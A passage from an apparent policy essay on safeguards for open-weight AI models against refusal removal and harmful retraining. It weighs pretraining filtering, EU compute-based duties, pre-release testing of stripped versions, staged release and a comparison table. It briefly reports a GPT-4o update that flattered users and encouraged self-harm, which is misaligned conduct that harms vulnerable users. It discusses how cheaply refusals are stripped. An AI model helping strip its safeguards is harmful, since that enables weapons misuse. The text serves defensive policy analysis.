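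The same property that would make filtering work against a dangerous user would therefore make it work against a dissident. This is a reason to filter only a few subjects and to publish which ones. But filtering seems to work best on broad fields, so a developer may have to choose between a narrow filter that lets some dangerous knowledge through and a broad one that takes useful biology away from everybody. Losing some useful biology may be worth it to guard against weapons that could kill thousands of people, but it would be much harder to justify for ordinary crime.

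### What the law counts as a modification

European law already places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, but these would apply to a person who removes refusals only if that person counts as a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies such a model would generally count as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

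Removing refusals takes little or no training, so it falls far below that threshold. Even the heaviest retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only 305 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of the roughly 183 billion that would equal a third of those models' original training. A rule based on the amount of computing used therefore would not cover the hobbyists, and it probably would not cover most specialists either.

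The threshold sensibly spares the many businesses that adapt a model to their own documents from duties designed for companies such as Meta or OpenAI. But a rule aimed at refusal removal would have to depend on what the change does to the model. It could, for example, apply to anyone who publishes or rents out a version without refusals, if the original is capable enough to be dangerous.

Such a rule would be easiest to enforce against companies, which have addresses and take payments. It would probably persuade some hobbyists to stop. But a dangerous user needs only one good model, and he could still find one even if most producers obeyed the law. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would at least avoid prosecuting people over small ones that offer little more than a search engine does.

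### Testing the stripped version before release

A developer has full control over an open model only until its release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss, an open model. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

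Developers could therefore remove the refusals themselves before release and test what remains. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported testing it against harmful retraining before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may miss serious dangers or add superficial safeguards that look good only until someone tampers with them.

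To find out whether general tools would be enough for a dangerous user, a developer needs to test two altered versions of its model, as OpenAI did: one with only its refusals removed, and one that has also had the best available training in the hazardous field. If the first already gives dangerous help, anyone with a general refusal-removal tool could get that help once the model is released. If only the second does, a user would need a specialist to train the model, at least until someone shared a trained version. If neither does, the release probably adds little danger for now.

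The tests would need to measure how much practical help the model gives, not just whether it answers. They also can't cover every later improvement, since the parameters will still be in circulation in five years, when people may have better ways to retrain them or better software to combine them with. A developer would have to leave a safety margin for this, and nobody knows how large it should be.

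A developer can gather more evidence by releasing a model in stages. It might first offer the model through its own service, or to a limited group, and watch how people use it. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's computers or giving out an encrypted version. Splitting a model makes it slower and may let attackers reconstruct the missing part, while current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Any of these measures would delay the free ride, but hobbyists could start work on the complete model once the developer published it.

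A careful developer can't solve the problem alone. If it withholds a model because the model is too dangerous with its refusals removed, but a rival publishes an equally capable one, the dangerous user will use the rival's. Testing would end the free ride only if every developer at or near the frontier did it and was willing to act on a bad result. That would be hard to achieve, but there are far fewer of these developers than hobbyists, and each has to decide before anyone else has a copy.

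The table judges each safeguard by what has happened so far, or by what would probably happen if developers or governments adopted it.

| Safeguard | Against general refusal removal | Against specialist retraining | Against copying once someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant refusals | Fails against determined attacks | Fails | No effect |
| Thorough filtering before pretraining | Leaves little hazardous knowledge to unlock | Cheap to undo in computing, perhaps costly in data and expertise | No effect |
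| Suppression during pretraining | Similar to filtering | Takes more retraining to undo, but tested only on small models and medicine | No effect |
| Deleting producers' models | Little effect while tools and originals remain | Could remove openly hazardous models | Weak, because copies survive |
| Acting against redistributors | No effect | No effect | Makes copies less convenient to find and run |
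| Customer checks by hosted services | Help only with models too large to run at home | Little effect | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Legal duties based on computing used | Miss it entirely | Miss nearly all of it | No effect |
| Testing stripped versions, and withholding dangerous models | Works if all leading developers take part | Works if the tests include specialist training | Works, because there is nothing to copy |
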